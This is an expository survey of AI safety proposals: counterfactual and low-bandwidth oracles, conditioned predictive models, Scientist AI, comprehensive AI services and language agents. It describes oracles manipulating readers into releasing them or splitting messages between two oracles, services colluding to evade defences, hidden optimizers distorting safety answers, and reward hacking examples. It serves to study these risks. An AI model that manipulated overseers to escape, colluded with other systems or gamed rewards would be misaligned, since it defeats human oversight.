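where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity in question, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. Only unread answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* in the case where nobody reads its answer. An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, provided the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

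In the bank example, suppose the newspaper hides one forecast in a hundred. With no forecast to read, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. A hidden forecast of 0.05 then has an expected loss of 0.0475, against about 0.91 for a hidden forecast of 0.98. Multiplying both losses by the 1/100 chance of hiding the forecast doesn't change which is lower, so the oracle reports 5%. When the newspaper prints that figure, depositors stay calm and the forecast remains accurate.

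This removes the incentive to bring the bank down, but a forecast can still do damage. A weaker bank might have a 60% chance of failing if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual oracle would report 60%, readers would panic, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

It also reduces accuracy, as Armstrong and O'Rourke found when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the network's forecast stayed hidden, a company earned its normal profit. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones didn't. For example, a company with a normal profit of 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the network's training didn't reward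 that forecast.

Whether that matters depends on the question. An investor who wants to know what the profit will be after the forecast is published gets the wrong figure. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers wants forecasts that turn into self-negating prophecies. A regulator who reads that the weaker bank has a 60% chance of failing can rescue it, so the useful figure is its chance of failing without the warning. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

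The method also limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, and the relevant events must happen even when nobody has read the answer. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to test the treatment in the erasure cases too, without the oracle's advice. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The original oracle could anticipate that, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

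### Choosing from a short list

The other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people believe are harmless. In the extreme case it can only say yes or no, and a one-word answer seems unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, its makers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

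An oracle has to treat each question separately, because one that maximized its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across individually harmless answers. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

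Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not protect the bank. Suppose it can answer only "fail" or "survive" and is rewarded for being right. "Survive" would be right 95% of the time, but "fail" would start the run and be right 98% of the time, so the oracle answers "fail". Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize this as the worst kind of question for the design, because the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. They recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

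Unlike with the counterfactual oracle, people can reward this oracle for answers they have read and used. To choose among several research projects, for example, they could fund the oracle's pick and a random one, then reward the oracle by how much better its pick turned out, using any measure they like. But the oracle can only pick a project from the list, and can't write a research plan or explain its choice.

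Both designs are for agents that answer questions, and they work by arranging the reward. They assume that the oracle pursues the reward as its makers defined it, one question at a time. Goal misgeneralization could break that assumption, since a system that earned high rewards in training might have learned to pursue something else. A pure predictor would avoid this problem, but no one knows how to train one.

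### Language models as predictors

Large language models made pure predictors seem less hypothetical, because developers begin by training them to predict text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed treating such a model as a predictor of the world that sees it only through a "camera", meaning the whole process that collects text from the internet. To predict that text well, the model has to work out a good deal about the world that produced it.

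A prompt then acts as a condition. The user specifies that some text exists, and the model predicts what text goes with it. For example, a user might supply an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for one from a year later, which requires the model to predict the year's work in between. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the model optimizes each prediction separately and never gives a worse one now to make later ones easier. Such a predictor has no reason to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions.

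Such a predictor could still give dangerous answers. It predicts what a camera will show, which may differ from what is true. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera, a perfect prediction of the camera's picture may show the diamond still in its vault. A more serious problem is that the predictor may imitate another AI. Someone who asks for a brilliant research paper from ten years ahead may get a prediction of what a future AI would write. That AI might have bad goals, and the paper could serve them even though the predictor doesn't share them. Hubinger and colleagues would try to prevent this by choosing conditions that make the model predict what human authors would write.

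They called this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, mainly because prediction is a simple objective and may therefore be easier to instil. They were unsure whether the description fits models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the outputs that human raters prefer. They also listed more worrying possibilities for what a network trained on text might be, including a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

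Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think both stages of this training cause problems, as they explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A network that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and feedback from raters then rewards it for how its outputs affect people. They would train a predictor differently from the start.

### How Scientist AI is meant to stay without goals

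The proposed Scientist AI has two parts, one that generates theories and another, the Predictor, that estimates probabilities. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the system's safeguards in general terms. A 2026 paper sets out formal requirements for the Predictor.

Software would first sort every training record as either a fact that someone measured, computed or proved, or a statement that some person or organization made. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would be recorded as something the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025. The Predictor has to explain why people make the claims they do, and one possible cause it must always consider is that the claim is true. Users can then ask whether something is true, and not just what a person would say about it. If a training text contains a plea not to be switched off, an ordinary language model learns to continue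 the plea, while the Predictor is supposed to learn only that somebody made it.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement has after one updates a prior on the data:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *P*₀ is the prior, *D*ₙ the fixed set of *n* records, *y* the statement in question and *x* its context. The prior and the data determine one correct probability for each query, and the training loss is zero only when the Predictor gives the correct probability for every query. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a system should get safer with more computing power, because its answers would get closer to the correct probabilities.

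Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards, penalizes or selects a version of the Predictor because of what its answers bring about. Developers may not choose between saved versions based on how well they did after release. They can add observations of what followed from an answer to the data for a later model, but the current model never learns from them. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one query to the next.

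Bengio and colleagues define this precisely in terms of symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping their labels should make no difference to training or, ideally, to the Predictor. In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for "right" makes that the actual probability. A forecaster could therefore steer the number without ever being wrong. To steer it to +5 from both 3 and −3, the forecaster would have to put "right" above 50% at both positions. Symmetry rules that out, because a forecast of 70% for "right" at 3 requires 30% at −3. But a forecaster could still steer the number to 0, because pulling inward from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the requirement is hard to test from a system's answers.

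Ordinary code, called the scaffold, controls which answers are released. It can query the Predictor for the odds of some harm with and without the answer's release, and withhold the answer if releasing it would raise those odds too much. In the bank example, publishing the answer 0.98 raises the odds of failure from 1:19 to 49:1, a factor of 931, so a scaffold that checked for bank failures would withhold it.

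In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested avoiding self-fulfilling forecasts by asking for predictions in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. This has the same benefits and drawbacks as the counterfactual oracle. In their 2026 paper, the Predictor instead works out the effects of publishing each possible forecast. The scaffold then looks for a self-consistent forecast, and if there are several, it chooses using rules that people have written and audited. In the bank example, the Predictor would report that 0.05 and 0.98 are both self-consistent, and the scaffold would pick 0.05 because the bank survives. Someone has to choose when accurate forecasts lead to very different results, and this design makes the choice visible.

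### Whether training could produce a dangerous predictor anyway

A real network would only approximate the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

They group possible Predictors by how well each does on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training has favoured any of them, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

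Those figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the real ones. The argument for a small *R* is that a Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger repeatedly, in coordinated ways that get past the scaffold's checks, and few random Predictors would do that. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards harmful results, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them indirectly if whatever makes a Predictor capable also tends to make it dangerous. The theorem has to assume that this effect is limited, and much of the disagreement about Scientist AI concerns that assumption.

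One objection is that accurate prediction is itself a goal, and a capable system might seek more computing power or a more predictable world to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor never gains from making the world easier to predict, because its training data are fixed and later events don't affect its score. This answers the worry that training would reward such behavior, but it doesn't rule out the network developing a goal that training didn't reward.

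They separately consider an optimizer hidden in the network's weights, which might give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that bear on safety. They reply that the Predictor has to break its reasoning into statements in ordinary language and give each a probability, which feeds into the final answer. A hidden scheme would therefore have to show up in the explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalizes. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they haven't fully solved the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

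Commenters on an online summary of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues raised other objections. One thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents, since a program that only grades chess moves becomes a player once somebody plays the move it grades highest. A defender of the general approach replied that agency comes in degrees and depends on training. In the defender's view, a competent system scored in training by a company's share price over several years will almost certainly become a powerful agent, while a system scored only on its outputs, and not on what they cause, sits at the other extreme. The critic accepted this spectrum and agreed that the proposals probably move a system toward the safer end, but expected most of the safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. Another commenter added that a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach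 the same ability, and that the extra computation might bring back some of the agency.

The critic also noted that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, so a superhuman system could choose the one whose answers suited it. The Bayesian target avoids this in theory, because a posterior averages over the competing models, but a network that only approximates the average could still favor one.

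Someone else claimed that acting on an oracle's advice turns it into an agent. The defender replied that agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, and would choose different outputs if people planned to respond differently. An oracle selects its answers for truth, whatever people do with them. The defender set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which are a real exception. In the bank example two answers are true, so selecting for truth doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

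The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, several Predictors working together, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The arrangement would include independent verification and operational controls around both. The safety of such a system also depends on the code that decides which forecasts to act on.

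## Comprehensive AI services: many bounded systems in place of one agent

Tool AI and oracles both limit what a single system may output. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems with none of them in charge, and argues that they could do everything people would want from a superintelligent agent. Drexler wrote the work as a series of online documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published them together.

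Comprehensive AI services is both a forecast and a recommendation. Drexler thought developers were already building AI this way and could continue to do so up to superhuman ability. He also thought they should, because it is safer. If his forecast is right, developers would give up little by following his recommendation.

### Services and their limits

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a translation, or another program, such as a car's steering software that uses the locations of pedestrians. The word describes what a system does, not how it works, so some services are agents, including self-driving cars. "Comprehensive" means that the collection of services can perform any task, because it includes the service of developing new services. The collection therefore has general intelligence even if no single system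 in it does.

Drexler often uses translation as his example. A translation program takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. Extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry would help it translate, but its goal still wouldn't extend beyond the text. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, under which a superhuman intelligence could have the goal of translating one sentence. A system with that goal would only waste time by acquiring resources or protecting itself.

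A bounded task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, remarking that a program trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. A chess service might instead have to find the best move it can in one minute on one computer.

Developers can impose many of these limits without understanding the network's internals. They can restrict the size of the network, restore it to a saved state after each job, or withhold information the task doesn't require. For example, a system that has never seen any language can't work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics.

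Drexler also argues that strong optimization can make a system safer, provided developers penalize computing use and side effects. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, if two programs translate equally well but one also spends computing power on modelling its owners, the penalty favours the other. But this removes only abilities whose computing use and side effects outweigh their contribution to the task. Planning and predicting people's reactions are useful in many jobs, so optimizing for those jobs would preserve them.

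### Research without a self-improving agent

Drexler thinks AI could improve just as quickly without any system repeatedly redesigning itself, which is how a system becomes superintelligent in many accounts of AI risk. Progress in AI lets people automate more human tasks, including more of the AI research that people still do. This will speed up AI research, which will bring more progress.

The work can be divided among many programs. One might search for better network designs while others develop training methods, write tests or design chips. Developers then use the results to build new products, including better versions of the research programs. By 2019 researchers had used reinforcement learning to discover network designs and training algorithms.

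The products don't have to learn while they work. A fleet of *N* self-driving cars gathers driving experience *N* times as fast as one car. A central service can use this experience to train a new version and test it before sending it to the cars. Each car gets better without having a goal of improving itself.

Drexler distinguishes between people participating in this research, guiding it and monitoring it. Only participation has to slow the research down, since people can set objectives and watch for danger from outside the research loop. He thinks basic research needs little supervision because a new algorithm doesn't affect the world until somebody builds it into an application. This assumes that the research programs stay separate from the world while they run and test new systems. Drexler doesn't specify what monitors should look for or how they should intervene.

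### A drug, from request to trial

Drexler discusses Nate Soares's example of someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer. The request doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including designing experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and treating patients, and the law already requires human oversight of some of them.

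He describes a chain of services for engineering design, though he doesn't follow a particular drug from start to finish. Applied to a drug, the chain might look like this.

| Stage | Who or what carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Researchers, with a dialogue service that asks which patients need the drug and which side effects they could accept | A description in ordinary language |
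| Specification | A service that turns the description into measurable targets, which the researchers correct | Limits on toxicity, dose and cost |
| **Proposal** | A molecule-design service | 500 candidate molecules |
| Criticism | Separately built services that predict each molecule's effects and look for dangers | A score and a list of risks for each candidate |
| **Choice** | Researchers | Three molecules to make |
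| Laboratory work | A service with a fixed budget and a list of permitted experiments | Results from cells and animals |
| **Approval** | An ethics committee and a regulator, who review a plan from a trial-design service | Permission for a human trial, or a refusal |
| Improvement | A central development service | Better design and prediction services for the next project |

The design service searches only over molecules, so it can't propose a kidnapping. The laboratory service can act on the world, but only by running permitted experiments on molecules the researchers have chosen. No service has both the aim of curing the disease and the freedom to pursue it by any means.

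The design service could still mislead the researchers about its candidates. Drexler would prevent this by scoring its advice on how well the advice would work if people followed it, much as Karnofsky's tool scores plans. Suppose molecule A would be worth 10 if the researchers made it, but it looks so odd that they are only 50% likely to do so. Molecule B would be worth 8, and they are 90% likely to make it. A service that earns points for actual results can expect 5 from recommending A and 7.2 from recommending B. It could also raise the 5 to nearly 10 by hiding whatever looks odd about A. If the score assumes that the researchers accept the advice, A gets 10 and B gets 8, and the service gains nothing by making either more attractive.

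Drexler notes that competition could undo this. If developers succeed by selling the advice customers like best, they will end up with services that tell people what they want to hear.

### Why build an agent at all?

A single agent that developed drugs would itself have to understand the request, design molecules and predict their effects. Drexler argues that combining these abilities in one system wouldn't make any of them easier to build, and would remove the points at which people can test a component or get a second opinion from an independent critic. He concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value".

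Drexler still expects AGI to arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want it and advanced services would make it easier to build. He also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He claims that very capable services will, or easily could, come before very capable general agents, so people could use the services to prepare.

One group of services could invent attacks while another designed defences, in simulations that favoured the attackers. Before any dangerous agent appeared, people would put the successful defences in place, along with surveillance and far more resources than an attacker could gather. Drexler points out that Bostrom defines a "superpower" as an advantage that only one agent can have at a time, so a superintelligent agent wouldn't have one if everyone else already had superintelligent help.

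The defending services might collude with the agent instead. Drexler thinks this is easy to prevent if there are many services with different knowledge and roles, and any one of them could expose the collusion. Some services can also be fixed functions, which always give the same output for the same input and so can't negotiate. These precautions would be weaker if most services were copies of one model, since the copies might all make the same mistake or share the same hidden goal.

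The defences also take time to build, and Drexler's account assumes that nobody interferes in the meantime. Anyone hoping to seize power would have a reason to build an agent before the defences were ready, and might find one very valuable even if the rest of the economy had no use for one.

### One trained system against many modules

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, talked with Drexler several times before publishing his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepts much of the forecast, and expects AI services to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any one system can do nearly all of them. For instance, a network might imitate lawyers well enough by learning from court documents, without understanding the law as people do.

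Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Any safe design whose conditions limit the jobs it can do faces this difficulty. Ngo also says he broadly agrees with most of the points in a summary of the report that Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had published a few days earlier.

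Ngo doubts that people can divide every complex task into separate parts, and gives writing his comments on Drexler's ideas as an example. He had to keep in mind a general impression of those ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much of what he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays.

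Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it communicates with the others. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole network on the final result, and its internal divisions form during training. Ngo points out that this was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. If services don't have to perform known tasks, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination could still be dangerous.

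Drexler doesn't think end-to-end training will scale to every task at once. He asks what single score could be used to train one network both to drive well and to make witty conversation. Components trained on a wider range of data may also do better than a system trained for one job. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a car trained only on road data might not predict it, but a component trained on playground data would.

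He also cites a translation network in which one part sends pieces of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts began with the same design and specialized during training, which he takes as evidence that broad systems divide work among specialized parts. But they specialized in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning that nobody had assigned, so the example supports Ngo's objection at least as well as it supports Drexler's reply.

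Large language models have since provided a better test. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. It turned out that a single training task, predicting text, could teach one network to translate, hold a conversation and write programs. In 2023 Drexler looked back at the report in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*. He thought its abstract picture of how people develop and organize AI still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

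That seems a fair verdict on how AI products are organized. Companies train language models centrally, release them in fixed versions and sell access to them as a service. They often connect the models to separate programs for searching, calculating or running code. But the report predicted the central component much less well. It claimed that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, whereas a general language model can at least attempt both jobs. Ngo had argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would probably be more efficient to unify services that needed similar faculties.

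Language models weaken Drexler's argument that specialization makes services safe. A company can still give a language model a short, bounded job, but the model has many abilities the job doesn't need. The limits on what it does come mostly from its instructions and the surrounding software, which the company can change without building a new model.

### When bounded parts make an agent

People often argue that any collection of rational systems will behave like one larger agent. They base this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replies that the theorem applies to individuals, and that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. Rational agents can compete with each other, and can even reach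 results that all of them like less than some alternative. In the drug example, the critic services have the job of finding fault with the design service's molecules. The theorem's conditions are also easy to meet, since even a system that never does anything meets them.

This shows that a collection of services doesn't have to be an agent, but Drexler accepts that it could still become one. People could combine services to build any agent they liked. He also calls the unintended emergence of agents a real concern, because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He imagines a reinforcement learning system with access to the internet and other AI services, whose objective is to increase the money in certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

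Something similar could happen more gradually in the drug company. Suppose its managers adjust the whole chain to increase the number of drugs that win approval each year. A toxicity predictor that is slightly too optimistic lets more molecules through to trials, and some of those may win approval. The managers might therefore keep that version, even though nobody wanted a misleading predictor. To preserve the separation that Drexler relies on, they would have to judge the predictor only on its accuracy.

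Drexler attributes much of the fear that AI systems will want things to the example of living creatures. Animals have to stay alive, learn from their own experience and reproduce, whereas developers can copy software, run it only when they need it and replace it with a better version. Software is most likely to survive if people find it useful, a tendency Drexler calls a "tropism", after the way plants grow towards light. An economy also acquires resources and improves its technology, though people don't think of it as having a will. Tropisms can be harmful even without a will behind them, and Drexler expects AI services to get better at pleasing the people they harm, as addictive games already do.

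### Keeping a goal for years

A drug may take ten years to develop, and in the example the researchers have to notice when a failed safety test means going back to the design stage. Ngo expects pressure to hand such work to an overseer, an AI trained to combine other services for any task that comes up. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to work on one plan from start to finish. If it had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

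Drexler divides coordination into bounded jobs too, such as consulting users, selecting services, allocating resources and checking the results. Ngo anticipated this reply and said their real disagreement would then be whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. In 2023 Drexler developed his side of the argument as "open agencies", in which separate AI systems propose, criticize and carry out plans, while people choose among the plans.

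Drexler expects people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, but sees less reason for them to give up control of strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can approve quick responses in advance. Ngo replies that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. The company might end up with one system making all its decisions in pursuit of an unbounded goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

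Ngo also thinks that once people can build unified agents, these will eventually overtake collections of services, because they will be more efficient and will work harder at improving themselves. He therefore thinks most technical research should address the risks from agents, even if services are much safer, unless the risks from services are much easier to reduce. For example, if agents posed a 50% risk and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine tenths would remove only 4.5.

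A collection of services can also pursue a goal for years without a permanent overseer. Suppose the drug company stores its aim in a project file. Each morning it starts a new copy of a service that reads the file, orders the next experiment, records the results in the file and stops. Each copy works for one day and keeps no memory of it afterwards. But together, the file and the daily copies select and carry out actions for years to bring about one outcome, so the whole arrangement is an agent. Drexler's chain avoids this only as long as the researchers choose what to do next.

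## Language agents: goals and plans kept in readable text

A language agent is structured much like the drug company's project file and the services that read it each morning. The text is kept between calls to the language model, which starts afresh each time. In an article published in *AI & Society* in August 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that such an arrangement is an agent, but argue that it is a comparatively safe one because people can read what it is trying to do.

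According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, some sentences in a language agent's files serve as beliefs or observations, and others as desires or plans. The scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around the model, determines which sentences the model receives and what happens to the text it returns. They mention several examples, including Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*, but rely mostly on a simulated town called Smallville.

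### How a Smallville character works

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built Smallville as a game similar to *The Sims* and put 25 characters in it, all run by a version of ChatGPT. They wrote a paragraph about each character's job and relationships, which the program split into separate memories. One character, Isabella Rodriguez, works at a café and starts with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there. (Park and colleagues say that characters do things only as shorthand, and don't claim that they have genuine agency.)

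Each character runs through the same steps.

1. The program records whatever is near the character as sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty". It adds them to the memory stream, a list of everything that has happened to the character, with the time of each entry and the time the program last used it.
2. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8.
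3. The whole memory stream is too long to fit in a prompt, so the program selects from it. It scores every memory by *recency + importance + relevance*, with each part rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.
4. Two or three times a day, when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the program starts a reflection. The model reads the latest 100 memories and suggests three questions they might answer. The program retrieves memories that bear on each question, and the model draws general conclusions, citing the memories that support them. These conclusions join the memory stream too.
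5. The model outlines the character's day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan also goes into the memory stream.
6. As the day goes on, the program keeps asking the model whether the character should carry on or react to something new. If the character reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. Ordinary game code then moves the character around the town.

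Reflection and planning both change what the characters do. Without reflection, a student called Klaus said he would like to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in his dormitory. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

Isabella's party shows how much the characters' behavior depends on their plans. Twelve other characters heard about it over two days of game time, and five came. Three of the others said they had something else to do. The remaining four said they were interested, but didn't come because they had not put the party in their plans for the day.

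Park and colleagues also had 100 people rank characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.9. Removing reflection lowered the score to 26.9, removing planning as well lowered it to 25.6, and removing all the stored memories lowered it to 21.2. Answers that people wrote for the characters scored 23.0. This is good evidence that the stored text affects what the model produces, but not that it controls everything the model produces, which would matter more for safety.

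### What the sentences do and what the model does

The stored sentences contain what is particular to one character, such as Isabella's party, the people she knows and what happened to her that morning. The scaffolding decides when to use them, and the language model does the reasoning and supplies general knowledge. If a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off without needing a sentence in her file that says fires are dangerous. Someone who read her whole file would therefore see only part of what she acts on.

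In an earlier online version of their argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that language agents have beliefs and desires. In the journal article, they say only that the agents function as though they do. The argument doesn't depend on which version is right, because it requires only that people can predict a language agent the way they predict each other, by asking what it wants and what it believes. Philosophers call this way of predicting behavior folk psychology.

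### The argument for safety

The argument can be set out as five claims:

1. A language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences, and its architecture makes those sentences guide its actions.
2. People can therefore give it a goal in words, without designing a reward that stands in for the goal.
3. It will go on interpreting the goal correctly in new situations.
4. People can read its goals and plans, and stop it if they find something dangerous.
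5. Developers can build AGI in this way, and are likely to do so.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents significantly reduce the chance of a misalignment catastrophe.

**Giving the goal in words** is their answer to reward misspecification. Popov's reinforcement learner earned its reward by flipping the red Lego brick over instead of stacking it on the blue one. A language agent with a robot arm would instead be told to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and a model such as GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

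Their other example is *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Researchers rewarded a learner for hitting targets along the course, because rewarding it only for winning would have given it too little to learn from. Instead of finishing the race, it circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would tell a language agent to try to win, which gives it no reason to circle.

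This removes the need for a new reward for every task, which is probably the strongest part of the argument. But a language agent also needs a way to steer the boat. If its developers trained that part by reinforcement learning, they would have to choose a reward for it. They or someone else will also have trained the language model that interprets the instruction.

Language agents are meant to avoid goal misgeneralization by **interpreting the goal in new situations**. The system that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. A language agent that knows what keys are for should collect only as many as there are chests to open. When one online commenter told GPT-4 that any key would open any chest but would work only once, GPT-4 described taking just two keys. Like Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer, this tested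 what the model writes rather than what an agent does over a long task.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a system to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem. Its training had never separated colour from shape, so it didn't determine which one the system should follow. People can tell a language agent which of the two they care about, but only if they notice the ambiguity. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the model interprets their instructions.

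Power, like the keys, is a means to many ends, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that a system that can't tell means from ends might come to pursue power for its own sake. A language agent is less likely to make that mistake, but it could still seek power as a means, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does when it acquires resources. To prevent this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would give the agent constraints in words, such as an instruction not to harm humans.

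They also give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that misgeneralized. OpenAI trained it to answer harmless questions helpfully, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught. It seems to have learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful. A language agent relies on a model of this kind to interpret its goals, so claim 3 depends on how well the model's training has generalized.

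Language agents address uninterpretability by keeping their goals and plans in readable text. People can open the files to see what the agent is aiming at and how it intends to get there. They can also ask the model for a plan's advantages and disadvantages. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect its answers to match the changes it would make to the plan in other circumstances, though they offer no experiment on this. They contrast language agents with Gato, a single network that handles text, images and games without anything resembling stored beliefs and desires.

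To support claim 5, they point out that many people already regard language models that can handle images as a promising route to AGI. A language agent is such a model with scaffolding. To reach AGI, it would need more ways to act, enough memory for long plans and better reasoning, and they see no obstacle in principle to any of these. They also expect developers to favour language agents for being capable, easy to use and easy to understand.

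### The readable level and the unreadable level

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a personal level, which consists of the agent's beliefs, desires and plans, from a subpersonal level, where a neural network turns some sentences into others. They don't claim that anyone can read the language model itself, and they concede that language agents may bring little progress in understanding how neural networks work internally.

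They think people can work around this because people already do so with each other. Nobody can read a friend's intentions from their neurons, but the friend's reasons usually explain their actions. The comparison is fair but limited, because people have much more experience of each other than of how closely a given language model's behaviour follows the sentences in its prompt.

They say that a language agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored sentences. One online commenter objected that text in a file need not have its ordinary meaning, using the example of BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps its tasks in a queue. Suppose a programmer adds a function that negates every task before storing it and negates it again when retrieving it. If the agent is going to write a poem about existential risk, its file will say "Do not write a poem about existential risk". Someone who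 read the file without knowing about the function would think the agent was not going to write the poem.

They replied that they had never meant that stored sentences must have their ordinary meanings. They claim that people can work out a translation for any particular language agent from its architecture. Once people know that the queue negates everything, they can read it correctly and use it to give the agent goals.

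That answers the example, because the translation there is a short piece of code. Anyone who reads the code can see the rule, and the rule holds for every task the queue stores. In an ordinary language agent, the code puts the stored sentence about the party into a prompt, and the language model determines what plan comes back. Much of the translation therefore happens inside the model's network, at the level that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept is unreadable, so reading the architecture won't reveal it.

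People can still test this by changing a stored goal, running the agent again and seeing whether the plan changes as it should. A model that has learned from a huge amount of human writing probably uses most words much as people do, so the plain reading of a file will usually be a good guide to the agent's behaviour. But the evidence for this comes from one model in the cases people have tried, and even a thousand successful tests don't guarantee the next result in the way that a line of code does.

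Smallville provides some harmless examples of mismatches between the two levels. A character named Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Her file used the name for the man next door, but the model connected it with the eighteenth-century economist. Other characters walked into an occupied bathroom because the model treated a "dorm bathroom" as a room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest relabelling it a "one-person bathroom". One advantage of keeping information in words is that people can correct some mistakes by editing a phrase.

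Isabella's case is harder to correct. Other characters suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, although the ideas didn't fit the interests in her description. She later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training the model to follow instructions made the characters too cooperative. If so, this tendency influenced Isabella's behaviour without appearing among her goals, and over time it changed her stated interests.

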